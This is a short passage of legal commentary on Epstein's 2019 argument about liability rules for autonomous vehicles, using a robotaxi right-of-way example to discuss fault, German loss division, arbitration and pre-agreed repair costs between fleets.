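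Epstein (2019), in *Liability Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the rules of the road should change with technology but liability rules should not. This seems mostly right for collisions between two machines. A rule on which robotaxi gives way when both are leaving neighbouring stalls would prevent some collisions and make breach easy to prove when a car disobeyed it. That would help a careful company under the fault rule, in a German division of the loss, and in arbitration. The rule would not help much when both cars obeyed it and still collided, and the fleets might as well agree in advance to pay for their own repairs in those cases.
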